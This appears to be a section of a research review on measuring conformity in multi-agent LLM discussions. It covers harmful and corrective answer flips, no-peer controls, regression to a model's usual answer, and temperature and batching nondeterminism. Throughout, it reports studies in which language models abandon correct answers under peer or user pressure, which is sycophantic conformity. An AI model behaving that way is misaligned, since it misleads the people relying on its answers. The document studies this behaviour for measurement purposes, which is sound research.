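Even the comparison between 20.1% and 37.9% isn't quite fair, because the correct agents had more support. Three of the four peers shared the agent's answer in 52% of the correct cases but in only 29% of the wrong ones, and agents with more support change less often. Hao and colleagues therefore *standardise* both rates. They compute each rate separately for agents with zero, one, two or three supporting peers, then average the four results with the same weights for both groups:

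$$\text{standardised rate}=\sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s\, r_s$$

Here $r_s$ is the rate among agents with $s$ supporting peers, and $w_s$ is the proportion of such agents in the two groups combined.

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Weight | Correct agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6% | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
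| 2 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Standardised | | 24.4% | 33.1% |

The correction rate is still higher than the harm rate, but by 8.75 percentage points instead of nearly 18 (95% confidence interval 4.27 to 13.44). When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the standardised rates were 32.09% for harm and 40.42% for correction.

The row with three supporting peers gives the clearest comparison, since exactly one peer disagrees. When that peer was right, 18.9% of the wrong agents switched to its answer, while 6.3% of the correct agents switched when it was wrong. This suggests that the agents could sometimes tell a right answer from a wrong one, even without reading an argument. But in the top row, where agents had no support, they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. With full reasoning the gap widened, and 95.9% of correct agents gave up their answers,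 compared with 75.8% of wrong agents.

The number of correct peers also matters. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 stable agents that had started out wrong and gave each four peers with fixed stances, none of which matched the agent's own answer. They varied only how many of the four peers were right:

| Correct peers | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
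| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

If each agent had copied a random peer, the figures would have been 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. The actual figures were lower when correct peers were outnumbered and higher when they were in the majority, so the agents favored the most common answer more than its share of the peers would predict. Adding one correct peer against three that agreed on a wrong answer raised the figure by only 8.4 points, while adding a second, which made the split two against two, raised it by another 47.2. The researchers had to know the correct answers to set up these groups, so the results describe how agents respond to given peers, not how often such groups arise.

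A simpler way to account for opportunity is to report results separately by how many agents started out right. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports separate figures for questions on which at most one, exactly two, or at least three agents in a group of four were initially right. This method needs no weights, but it doesn't produce a single number for comparison.

### Does harm or correction dominate?

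Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, the opposite of what Hao and colleagues concluded. They had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then again after reading bare answers from six simulated peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers instead agreed on a wrong answer, the harmful flip rate rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the correct answer, the corrective flip rate rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

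Differences in how often wrong agents saw the right answer can't explain the disagreement. In this design, every wrong agent sees the right answer from six correct peers, which should make correction more likely than in a free discussion, where half of the stable wrong agents had no correct peer.

The baseline explains part of this difference, because the correct answer already has three votes there and three wrong answers have one each. Moving to six correct peers adds three votes for the correct answer, while moving to six wrong peers removes all three and puts six votes on one wrong answer. The increases of 47.3 and 18.8 points therefore follow from changes of different sizes. In the two unanimous conditions, the rates are 62.9% and 51.5%, so harm is still higher, but by 11.4 points. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model got wrong are probably harder, which may limit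 how much correct peers can help. Standardising by peer support, as Hao and colleagues do, doesn't remove this difference in difficulty.

The models also differ a great deal:

| Model | Harmful flips, mixed → all-wrong peers | Corrective flips, mixed → all-correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
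| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |

Mistral-7B contradicts the main result, because correct peers raised its corrective rate by 15.5 points and wrong peers raised its harmful rate by only 9.6. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Its corrective rate started at 55.6%, so it could rise by at most 44.4 points. The smaller increase is therefore another ceiling effect and doesn't show that the model resisted correction.

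The results of the two experiments are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In Hao and colleagues' data, the agents with no supporting peer most resemble those facing six unanimous opponents, and for them too harm was more frequent than correction. But only 98 of the 1,466 stable correct agents had no supporting peer. Most had two or three, and at that level of support correction was clearly more frequent than harm. Hu, who is also a co-author of *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, similarly found that a unanimous wrong panel produced about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Whether harm or correction is more frequent seems to depend largely on how often agents face unanimous opposition, which experimenters set themselves when they script the peers.

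The evidence that correction dominates in free discussion is also fairly weak. Across eight combinations of models and benchmarks, Hao and colleagues counted at least as many corrective as harmful flips among the stable agents that adopted a peer's answer after seeing stances. But in seven of them, the confidence interval for the corrective share of these flips includes 50%. In the eighth, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the share was 54.2%, with an interval from 50.5% to 57.9%. Wynn and colleagues found more harm than correction, in experiments that included groups of stronger and weaker models and lacked a no-peer control.

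*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two mathematical accounts that reach different conclusions about discussion. In one, discussion can amplify a correct answer if the group starts with a correct "seed". In the other, identical agents that all see one another don't move toward the right answer on average, so gains from corrective flips and losses from harmful ones cancel out in expectation. The first account doesn't apply to the 891 cases above, where a wrong agent had no correct peer and so nobody in the group had the right answer.

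Judging any attempt to make agents more robust requires both rates, because a method that reduces harmful flips can also reduce corrective ones. Qu and colleagues asked models to think step by step and, separately, to reflect on their answer before finalising it. In results pooled across prompts with and without an authority label on one peer, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful flips from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, and reflection cut them to 41.2%. But both methods also made corrective flips less frequent, with reflection reducing them from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were correct.

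Hu gives a reason why such methods tend to suppress both kinds of change. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing which original answers were right. Hu tested how well signals such as a model's stated confidence and its internal activations separate right original answers from wrong ones, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families.

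## Separating peer influence from answers that would have changed anyway

The flip rates discussed so far include answers that agents would have changed without seeing any peers. A no-peer control helps separate these changes from peer influence, but the result depends on the control's design.

### Three second answers from one starting point

After Round 0, Hao and colleagues ask each agent for a second answer in three separate calls, each with a different prompt. All three prompts repeat the question and the options, state the agent's previous answer without its reasoning, and end with the same request to reconsider. The no-peer prompt contains nothing else. The stance-only prompt adds the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning prompt adds their answers and reasoning.

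For GPT-4o, each of the 5,200 agent-question pairs then goes into the first row of this table that it fits:

| Category | What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing stances | 960 | 18.5% |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Kept its answer alone and with stances, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
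| Other | Kept its answer alone, but changed with peers to an answer that no peer had given | 143 | 2.8% |
| Stable | Kept its answer all three times | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The strict conformity rate leaves out the pairs that changed alone, because a change with peers proves little about an agent that changes without them:

$$\frac{960}{5200-1923}=\frac{960}{3277}=29.3\%$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 27.5% to 31.2%. On a second benchmark of difficult science questions, the rate was almost the same, at 29.2%.

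The same sorting works on the invented log. Suppose its Round 1 is the full-reasoning condition, and the five agents also answered alone and with stances only. Six of the ten pairs never change. The other four are as follows:

| Question and agent | Round 0 | Alone | With stances | With reasoning | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, B | P | P | P | Q | Reasoning-only adoption |
| 1, E | R | P | P | Q | Reconsideration instability |
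| 2, A | T | T | S | S | Strict conformity |
| 2, C | T | S | T | T | Reconsideration instability |

Two pairs change their answers alone, so the strict conformity rate is 1/8. The log contains three flips in Round 1, by B and E on Question 1 and by A on Question 2. Only B's and A's count as peer adoption, because E would have left R anyway. But E moved to P when answering alone and to Q after reading its peers' reasoning, so its peers may have determined its new answer. The first category therefore contains some peer influence that this method can't detect.

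### Why subtracting the flip rates is not enough

A simpler method is to subtract the flip rate without peers from the flip rate with them. For stances, this gives 46.85% − 36.98% = 9.87 percentage points, which is much less than the 18.5% of pairs that showed strict conformity. The counts published by Hao and colleagues explain the difference:

| | Changed with stances | Kept with stances | Total |
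|---|---|---|---|
| Changed alone | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Kept alone | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

Subtraction gives a net effect of 1,094 − 581 = 513 pairs, or 9.87% of 5,200. This figure doesn't show that in 581 pairs the agent changed its answer alone but kept it after seeing stances. In the invented log, C does this on Question 2, which offsets A's adoption of a peer's answer, so the flip rate is 2/10 in both conditions.

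The 581 pairs also cast some doubt on the strict conformity count. If peers had no effect and the differences between calls were pure chance, the 581 and the 1,094 would be about equal. Some of the 1,094 are therefore probably chance changes too. On the other hand, a peer who agrees with an agent may steady it, which would put real peer influence into the 581. If the calls are otherwise independent, stances set off somewhere between 513 and 1,094 changes that wouldn't have happened alone. (This leaves out agents like E, which would have changed anyway but to a different answer.)

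For some models, subtracting the share of answers changed alone from the share changed after seeing peers' stances gives a negative effect. Qwen3-Plus, an Alibaba model, changed 74.07% of its answers alone but only 47.83% after seeing stances, a difference of −26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model is very unstable when asked to reconsider, and that peers' stances narrow the range of its replies. It still showed strict conformity in 169 pairs, about 39% of the roughly 437 pairs in which its answer was stable alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed just 11.91% of its answers alone and had a strict conformity rate of about 22%. Comparing the two conformity rates without the instability figures would be misleading, because the Qwen3-Plus rate covers only about a quarter of its 1,685 pairs, while the DeepSeek-V4-Flash rate covers nearly nine-tenths of its pairs.

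### What one control call can miss

In this design, an agent counts as stable if it keeps its answer in a single control call. An agent that changes its answer half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and its next change then looks like peer influence.

Suppose that peers have no influence at all, half of the agents never change, and the other half change in 50% of calls. One control call classifies 75% of all agents as stable. Of these, the unsteady ones make up a third, and half of them change in the run with peers. If they land on a peer's answer, the apparent strict conformity rate is 16.7%, although the true rate is zero. In general, with $p$ for an agent's probability of changing in any one call and $k$ control calls that must all agree, the false rate is

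$$\frac{E[p\,(1-p)^k]}{E[(1-p)^k]},$$

where $E$ is the average over agents. Three control calls reduce it to 5.6% in this example. Landing on a peer's answer by chance is quite likely when the peers are copies of the same model, since their answers come from the same distribution. The control can also err in the other direction, as Hao and colleagues point out, by excluding an agent that changed by chance when alone but would also have conformed.

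Answers change by chance even at a sampling temperature of 0. Higher temperatures made answers change more often when models worked alone, without clearly raising strict conformity. On 198 science questions, three identical Round 0 calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of paired comparisons. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social-deduction game, ran the unaltered control twice because of such chance changes.

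The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. Starting from the same 594 answers, Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o either to "answer this question again" or to "reconsider this question". It changed 8.8% of its answers after the first request and 16.7% after the second. If the prompt with peers asks an agent to reconsider but the control asks it to answer again, about 8 percentage points of the measured peer influence will come from the difference in wording.

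The control also has to cover the same questions as the discussion. The solo flip rate was 16.7% across all 198 questions but 39.24% on the 105 where agents had disagreed. Agents disagree on questions the model is unsure about, so the lower rate from the full set can't serve as the baseline for disputed questions.

The control needs as many rounds as the discussion, because each round gives an agent another chance to change its answer. An agent that reconsiders alone only once has one chance, compared with three in a three-round discussion. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, the control agents receive the same message as the discussing agents in every round, but without the other agents' replies.

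Instead of classifying agents as stable or unstable, an experiment can measure how often a model gives each answer with and without peers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked each question 100 times alone and 100 times with scripted answers from other participants. They define the conformity shift as

$$\Delta_n=\frac{k_n}{N_n}-\frac{k_0}{N_0},$$

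where $k_n$ of $N_n$ replies choose the participants' answer when $n$ participants have given it, and $k_0$ of $N_0$ choose it alone. In one example, a version of GPT-6 had to complete a sentence about a boy's feelings at a new school. It chose "isolation" over "loneliness" in 41% of solo trials and in 81% after one participant had chosen "isolation". A single control call would have called the model either stable or unstable, more or less at random.

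This method can also detect movement away from peers. One model chose "deserted" in 43% of solo trials but in only 2% after ten participants had chosen it. The method's main disadvantage is that it requires hundreds of calls per question. Each trial was also a new conversation with no earlier answer from the model, so the shift doesn't measure how readily a model gives up an answer it has already stated.

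### Regression toward a model's usual answer

Suppose a model answers P in 80% of solo trials and Q in 20%. If an agent answers Q in Round 0 and its second answer is a fresh draw, it will switch to P 80% of the time. Its peers are copies of the same model, so most of them probably answered P, and the switch looks just like conformity to the majority. This effect is *regression toward the model's own answer distribution*, and it affects agents with unusual answers most.

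Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined it in about 760,000 controlled trials with eleven recent models. They studied pushback from a user, not from peers, so their numbers don't carry over to discussions, but the method does. Each trial replays a question, an answer the model has already given, and a line in which the user disagrees, followed by a request for a final answer. The control deletes the user's line and keeps everything else identical. For a line $\ell$ and questions $i=1,\dots,N$, the effect is

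$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i\ell}-r_{i0}\right),$$

where $r_{i\ell}$ is the share of replies that abandon the earlier answer when the line is present, and $r_{i0}$ is the share when it is absent.

Without pushback, the models mostly kept the answer in the transcript. On difficult arithmetic questions, three of them changed at most 1.1% of their answers, although fresh draws would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the experiment on re-ask wording. Its answers disagreed 22.4% of the time between fresh calls, but only 8.8% of the time when it was shown its earlier answer. Fresh solo answers are therefore a poor control for a discussion prompt that repeats the agent's previous answer.

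But pushback can release this hold. When the transcript contained an answer that the model gave in only a minority of its draws, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which the model returned to its usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models. The content of the user's line made little difference. The deleted-line control had already removed the changes that occur without pressure, so even a good control may not remove regression to the usual answer. Similarly, a peer's message in a discussion could cause an agent to abandon its answer without determining which answer it gives next.

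Opposing opinions also have a larger effect when a model is uncertain. Huang and Zhang had each model judge each of 240 short moral scenarios 21 times. The effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion was about 40 points larger where at least four of the 21 judgments differed from the rest than where all 21 agreed. Scenarios with unanimous judgments still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions moved most, because there were so many of these scenarios.

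Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found a similar pattern with scripted participants and six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini series. When the participants chose a word that the model had written in at least 5% of its open answers, the shift grew from 22 points with one participant to 49 with ten. For words the model had never written, the shift with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's usual one, 24 if it was somewhat similar, and 0 if it was very different. Regression can't explain these shifts, since the solo trials already measure how often the model chooses each word. Peers seem to mostly move a model between answers that were already plausible for it, at least when the task is to choose a word to complete a sentence.

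The answer format can also change the effect. Huang and Zhang asked for the final judgment as a free reply, a yes/no answer or a choice between two options. When they ranked models by their response to an opposing opinion, the rankings were similar across formats, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.93. For a bare challenge to the answer, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63. Pressure also made some models more likely to answer "no" however the question was phrased, which could be mistaken for a change of judgment. The control should therefore ask for the answer in the same format as the run with peers.

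### Longer prompts and unrelated reasoning

Peers' messages make the prompt longer, and extra text may unsettle an agent whatever it says. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with groups of ten copies of a model over three rounds. In one control, the agents revised alone. In the other, they received peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the share of agents that agreed on the most common answer to hard arithmetic problems:

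| Model | Alone | Unrelated reasoning | Peers' reasoning on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 55.2% | 48.7% | 42.3% |

For Qwen and Llama, agreement rose only when the reasoning was about the same problem, so longer prompts can't explain the rise. Ministral agreed less after discussion than alone, and unrelated reasoning produced about half of that drop. If the only comparison had been with solo revision, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of what the peers said.

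This control isn't fully neutral. The unrelated reasoning was coherent, so agents may have picked up useful arithmetic steps or a better layout from it, as Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge. It was also shorter, and with Qwen the prompts used about 11,100 tokens per problem in this condition, compared with 15,800 in the discussion.

*Who Convinced Whom?* suggests that unrelated reasoning can disturb an answer more than filler of the same length. The experimenters stopped Qwen3.5-9B right after it read the round's message and forced an answer before it wrote any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answer, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases after reading peers, against 22.3% in the no-peer control. Adding a repeated neutral sentence before the forced answer left this gap intact, but adding the model's own reasoning about a different question cut it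 from 43.0 to 4.6 points. However, the added text replaced the agent's reasoning, not a peer's message.

### Repeating an answer without a speaker

A peer's stance combines an answer with the information that someone gave it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the speaker and keeping the answer. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions from seven datasets. Each model answered once, received a block of inserted text, and answered again. They read the probability of each option letter directly and took the highest, so random sampling and faulty extraction could not cause flips. This also meant the models wrote no reasoning before answering.

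The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong. X is the wrong option that the model had given the highest probability.

| Text before the second answer | Harmful flips |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from Person 1 to Person 6 | 57.4% |
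| The same answer from a panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |

Neutral filler nearly doubled the harmful flip rate compared with a plain re-ask, but the repeated answer raised it far more. Compared with repeating the answer without naming a speaker, attributing it to an expert panel raised the rate by 12.9 points, while person labels lowered it by 9.1 points on average. Person labels raised the rate for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%.

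The effect didn't depend on exact repetition, as 65.9% of correct answers still became wrong when each line had different wording. The rate was 75.4% when two of the models answered without seeing the options, but about 49% of correct answers in this format also became wrong after a plain re-ask. The repeated answer therefore added about 26 points, compared with 56 in the main experiment.

Hu and Qu conclude that most apparent conformity doesn't require a speaker, and they count as social only what the speaker adds to the 66.5% baseline. This baseline suits claims about speakers, because the asserted answer stays the same while the speaker label changes. But it would understate the total influence of peers. In a real discussion, an agent's answer reaches the others only because that agent sent it, so subtracting the effect of the assertion would remove most of what peers contribute.

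An unattributed answer may also act as evidence, since a reader who sees it stated six times could reasonably take it as a hint. Hu and Qu favour this interpretation, and two of their tests support it. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the harmful flip rate was only 15.2%, so text that just looks like an answer isn't enough. In a separate test with two of the models, the rate was 97.0% for the bare lines, 98.9% when the prompt attributed them to a retrieved reference, and 52.0% when it called them an unrelated random string.

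But the evidence account doesn't explain all the changes. Text labelled as random shouldn't count as evidence, yet the 52.0% rate with it is far above the 7.5% from simply re-asking the same two models on the same datasets. And when the six lines stated the correct answer, the models still abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers, which they can't have done by following the inserted text. Some of the 66.5% is therefore probably due to disruption from the inserted block, so an experiment should also report how often agents moved to X itself.

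Replacing X with a randomly chosen wrong option made little difference, giving a harmful flip rate of 60.7%. These rates may be specific to small models that answer without reasoning. The newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested almost never moved to a word with a very different meaning, though the tasks were also different.

Repetition also complicates claims about the effect of majority size. With one line, the harmful flip rate was 91.6% when no speaker was given and 51.3% when the speaker was named. With six lines, the rate was 74.7% when the same line was repeated and 62.7% when the lines came from six different speakers. An agent facing six agreeing peers may therefore be responding to the repeated answer rather than counting independent opinions.

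### Arguments, conclusions and labels

A full peer message contains an argument as well as an answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* showed Qwen3.5-9B either the peers' final-answer lines or their reasoning with those lines removed, and measured the odds that the model would choose a disagreeing peer's answer over its own earlier one. Compared with the no-peer prompt, the bare answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8 and the reasoning by about 3.7. But reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious, so removing the final-answer line doesn't fully remove the answer.

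In another experiment, *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reverses only the conclusion of a peer's message. On three question-answering benchmarks, correcting a wrong conclusion raised accuracy by 22.7 to 46.0 points, and corrupting a correct one lowered it by 35.9 to 72.1 points. The stated conclusion therefore has a large effect even when the supporting text supports a different answer.

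Hao and colleagues instead kept a wrong answer fixed and varied the message around it. They gave three models 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead on those questions, and counted how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

| One peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
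| Generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A specific argument was more persuasive than generic text for all three models. Compared with a bare claim, the generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer but DeepSeek less likely, so text that looks like reasoning can itself affect whether a model adopts an answer. The messages also differed in length, with the generic text about 130 tokens longer than the claim and the specific argument about 100 tokens longer than the generic text.

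The GPT-4o column has a further problem. The prompt told the model it had previously answered correctly, but it had done so in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, the "peer" gave the same wrong answer that GPT-4o had given in Round 0, so a model that adopted it could partly be returning to its own answer. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because GPT-4o chose that wrong answer in only 8.2% of cases in a similar run without a peer. Using an agent's real previous answer avoids the problem.

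The label on a message affects a model's answer separately from the message's words. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, presenting a peer's reply as the agent's own previous reply, with the wording unchanged, raised the odds that the three models chose its answer by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the reply to another place in the prompt changed those odds by about 3% at most. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a fuller version of this control for agents that exchange messages in a game. The partner's text appears once as the partner's and once as the agent's own earlier message, and a fixed dummy text appears in the partner's format. Comparing these conditions separates the effects of the words, the label and the layout.

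### Choosing a control for each claim

| Claim | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| The discussion changed agents' answers | The same agents answer again alone, with the same earlier answers, wording, answer format and number of rounds |
| An agent moved toward its peers, beyond any return to its usual answer | Repeated answers with and without peers, to compare how often the agent gives the peers' answer |
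| The content of the messages mattered, beyond their length | Neutral text of the same length and layout, and if possible unrelated reasoning as well |
| Arguments mattered beyond the answers | Peers' stances without their reasoning |
| It mattered who gave the answer | The same text with no speaker or a different one |
| The number of peers mattered | One answer repeated as many times as there are peers |

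A study first needs a no-peer control, because no claim about peer influence is safe without it. Qu and colleagues use divided peers as a baseline, but that can't replace the control, because comparing two groups of peers doesn't show the effect of having peers rather than none.

Comparing a discussion with a solo run of the same length measures the effect of the whole exchange. It can't isolate the effect of one message in Round 2, because by then the agents in the two runs have different histories. To measure that effect, the experimenter can save the discussion just before the message, then continue it several times with the message and several times without it. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* uses saved games in this way, and the altered and unaltered versions share every model reply up to the first changed message.

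In the invented log, A's move from T to S on Question 2 counts as strict conformity because A kept T in one solo call. But A might answer S in nine of twenty more solo calls and in ten of twenty calls that include the peers' stances. The label would then be mostly due to chance. If the counts were one and fifteen, the stances would clearly have moved A. Showing A the answer S twice without naming a speaker would then show whether it mattered that B and D had given it.

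## Sampling temperature, repeated runs and error bars

The sampling temperature, which the experimenter chooses, partly determines how often an agent like A changes its answer by chance. Two experiments with the same model and questions but different temperatures can therefore produce quite different flip rates, even if peers have the same influence in both.

### What temperature does to an answer

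A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. Raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities at temperature $T$.

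Suppose a model answers with a single letter and chooses P, Q and R with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

An agent that ignores its peers and draws a new answer each round flips whenever two consecutive draws differ, which happens with probability $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. The table also gives the answer entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, and the chance that five such agents don't all agree in Round 0.

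| Temperature | P, Q, R | Flips by redrawing | Answer entropy | Five agents disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 54% | 1.30 bits | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 35% | 0.86 bits | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | 6% | 0.20 bits | 14% |

Peers have no influence in any row, yet the flip rate falls from 54% to 6%. A run with peers and its no-peer control therefore need the same temperature. (The entropies describe the underlying probabilities, and a value computed from only five answers tends to be lower.)

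The formula applies to single tokens. When an agent writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token of that reasoning, and lowering it can change which final answer is most common. Suppose a model starts with one of three methods, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first method always leads to Q and the other two to P, so at temperature 1 the model answers P 60% of the time. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the first method and answers Q, whereas applying the formula directly to the answers would predict P nearly every time. The effect of temperature on answers therefore has to be measured by asking each question repeatedly at each setting. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures answer consistency with repeated trials on multiple-choice benchmarks.

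### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

Hao and colleagues made three identical GPT-4o calls per question at temperature 0, and 22.4% of response pairs disagreed. At this setting the software picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. All the disagreement came from 62 of the 198 questions.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would differ between two identical calls. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the difference to batching. A server processes several users' prompts together, and the number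 of prompts in the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Software for running models has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

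Batching changes few tokens directly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at only 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were almost tied. If changes are independent, a 300-token reply has about a 43% chance of at least one at that rate, and everything after the first change may differ. On grade-school math problems, 53.8% of generated solutions differed in at least one token. A different token doesn't necessarily change the answer, but it can when two lines of reasoning are about equally likely.

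Numerical noise may also differ between experimental conditions. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it changed about half of the score gaps at two of three batch sizes. A no-peer prompt is shorter than one with four peers' replies, so a control might not have quite the same noise as the discussion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that reply length differed by up to 9,000 tokens when only the hardware or batch size changed, which is enough to push a reply past its length limit and cause an extraction failure.

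Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can use 32-bit arithmetic, which produced no token changes in the Qwen test, or batch-independent routines. Users of a hosted model have less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI provides a seed setting and a system fingerprint to help users track changes, but a seed fixes only the random draws, not the rounding. It therefore helps to save the fingerprint and to alternate calls between conditions, so that a server change affects all of them.

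Removing the noise completely can leave no disagreements to study. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, five GPT-4o agents received identical Round 0 prompts at temperature 0. If the system had been deterministic, they would have agreed on every question.

### What changed when experimenters varied the temperature

Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment on difficult science questions at three temperatures. The second column of the table shows how many agents changed their answers in the no-peer control. The third column shows the rate of strict conformity among agents that kept their answers in that control, and the last column shows the same events as a share of all agent-question pairs.

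| Temperature | Changed alone | Strict conformity, stable pairs | Strict conformity, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 29.2% | 17.7% |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | 25.9% | 14.1% |
| 1.0 | 47.3% | 27.0% | 14.2% |

Instability rose by eight points, while strict conformity among stable agents stayed between 26% and 29%. The 95% interval at temperature 0 runs from 24.2% to 34.4%, so the experiment can rule out only a fairly large change. The last column falls mainly because fewer agents passed the stability test at higher temperatures.

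De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how an agent's probability of choosing an opinion rises with the share of other agents who hold it. The curves for two models were nearly the same at temperatures 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Because the agents replied with only an opinion, the temperature formula would make the curve five times steeper at 0.1 than at 0.5 if sampling were the main source of randomness. A likely explanation is that the experimenters reshuffled the agents' names and order before each call, which caused most of the variation. The result may therefore not hold for agents that write out their reasoning.

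The peer's temperature seems to matter even less. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had a Llama and a Qwen model classify short texts as sarcastic or literal. Each model then read the other's label and explanation and answered again. The influence score, which measures how far the peer shifts the receiver's answer, varied by at most 0.01 across peer temperatures of 0.2, the default and 1.2. But the experiment used only cases in which the two models disagreed, so the receiver saw the opposite label at every temperature and only the wording of the explanation could vary.

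Temperature had a much larger effect on when agents agreed. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025), two agents assigned categories to 579 segments of tutoring conversations and discussed any disagreement. Higher temperature made immediate agreement less likely in all six models, with odds ratios from 0.07 to 0.59. If agents agreed at once on 80% of segments at temperature 0, these ratios would imply immediate agreement on between 22% and 70% at temperature 1, depending on the model. Agreement after discussion became more common in all six models, and failure to agree became more common in the five where it happened often enough to analyze.

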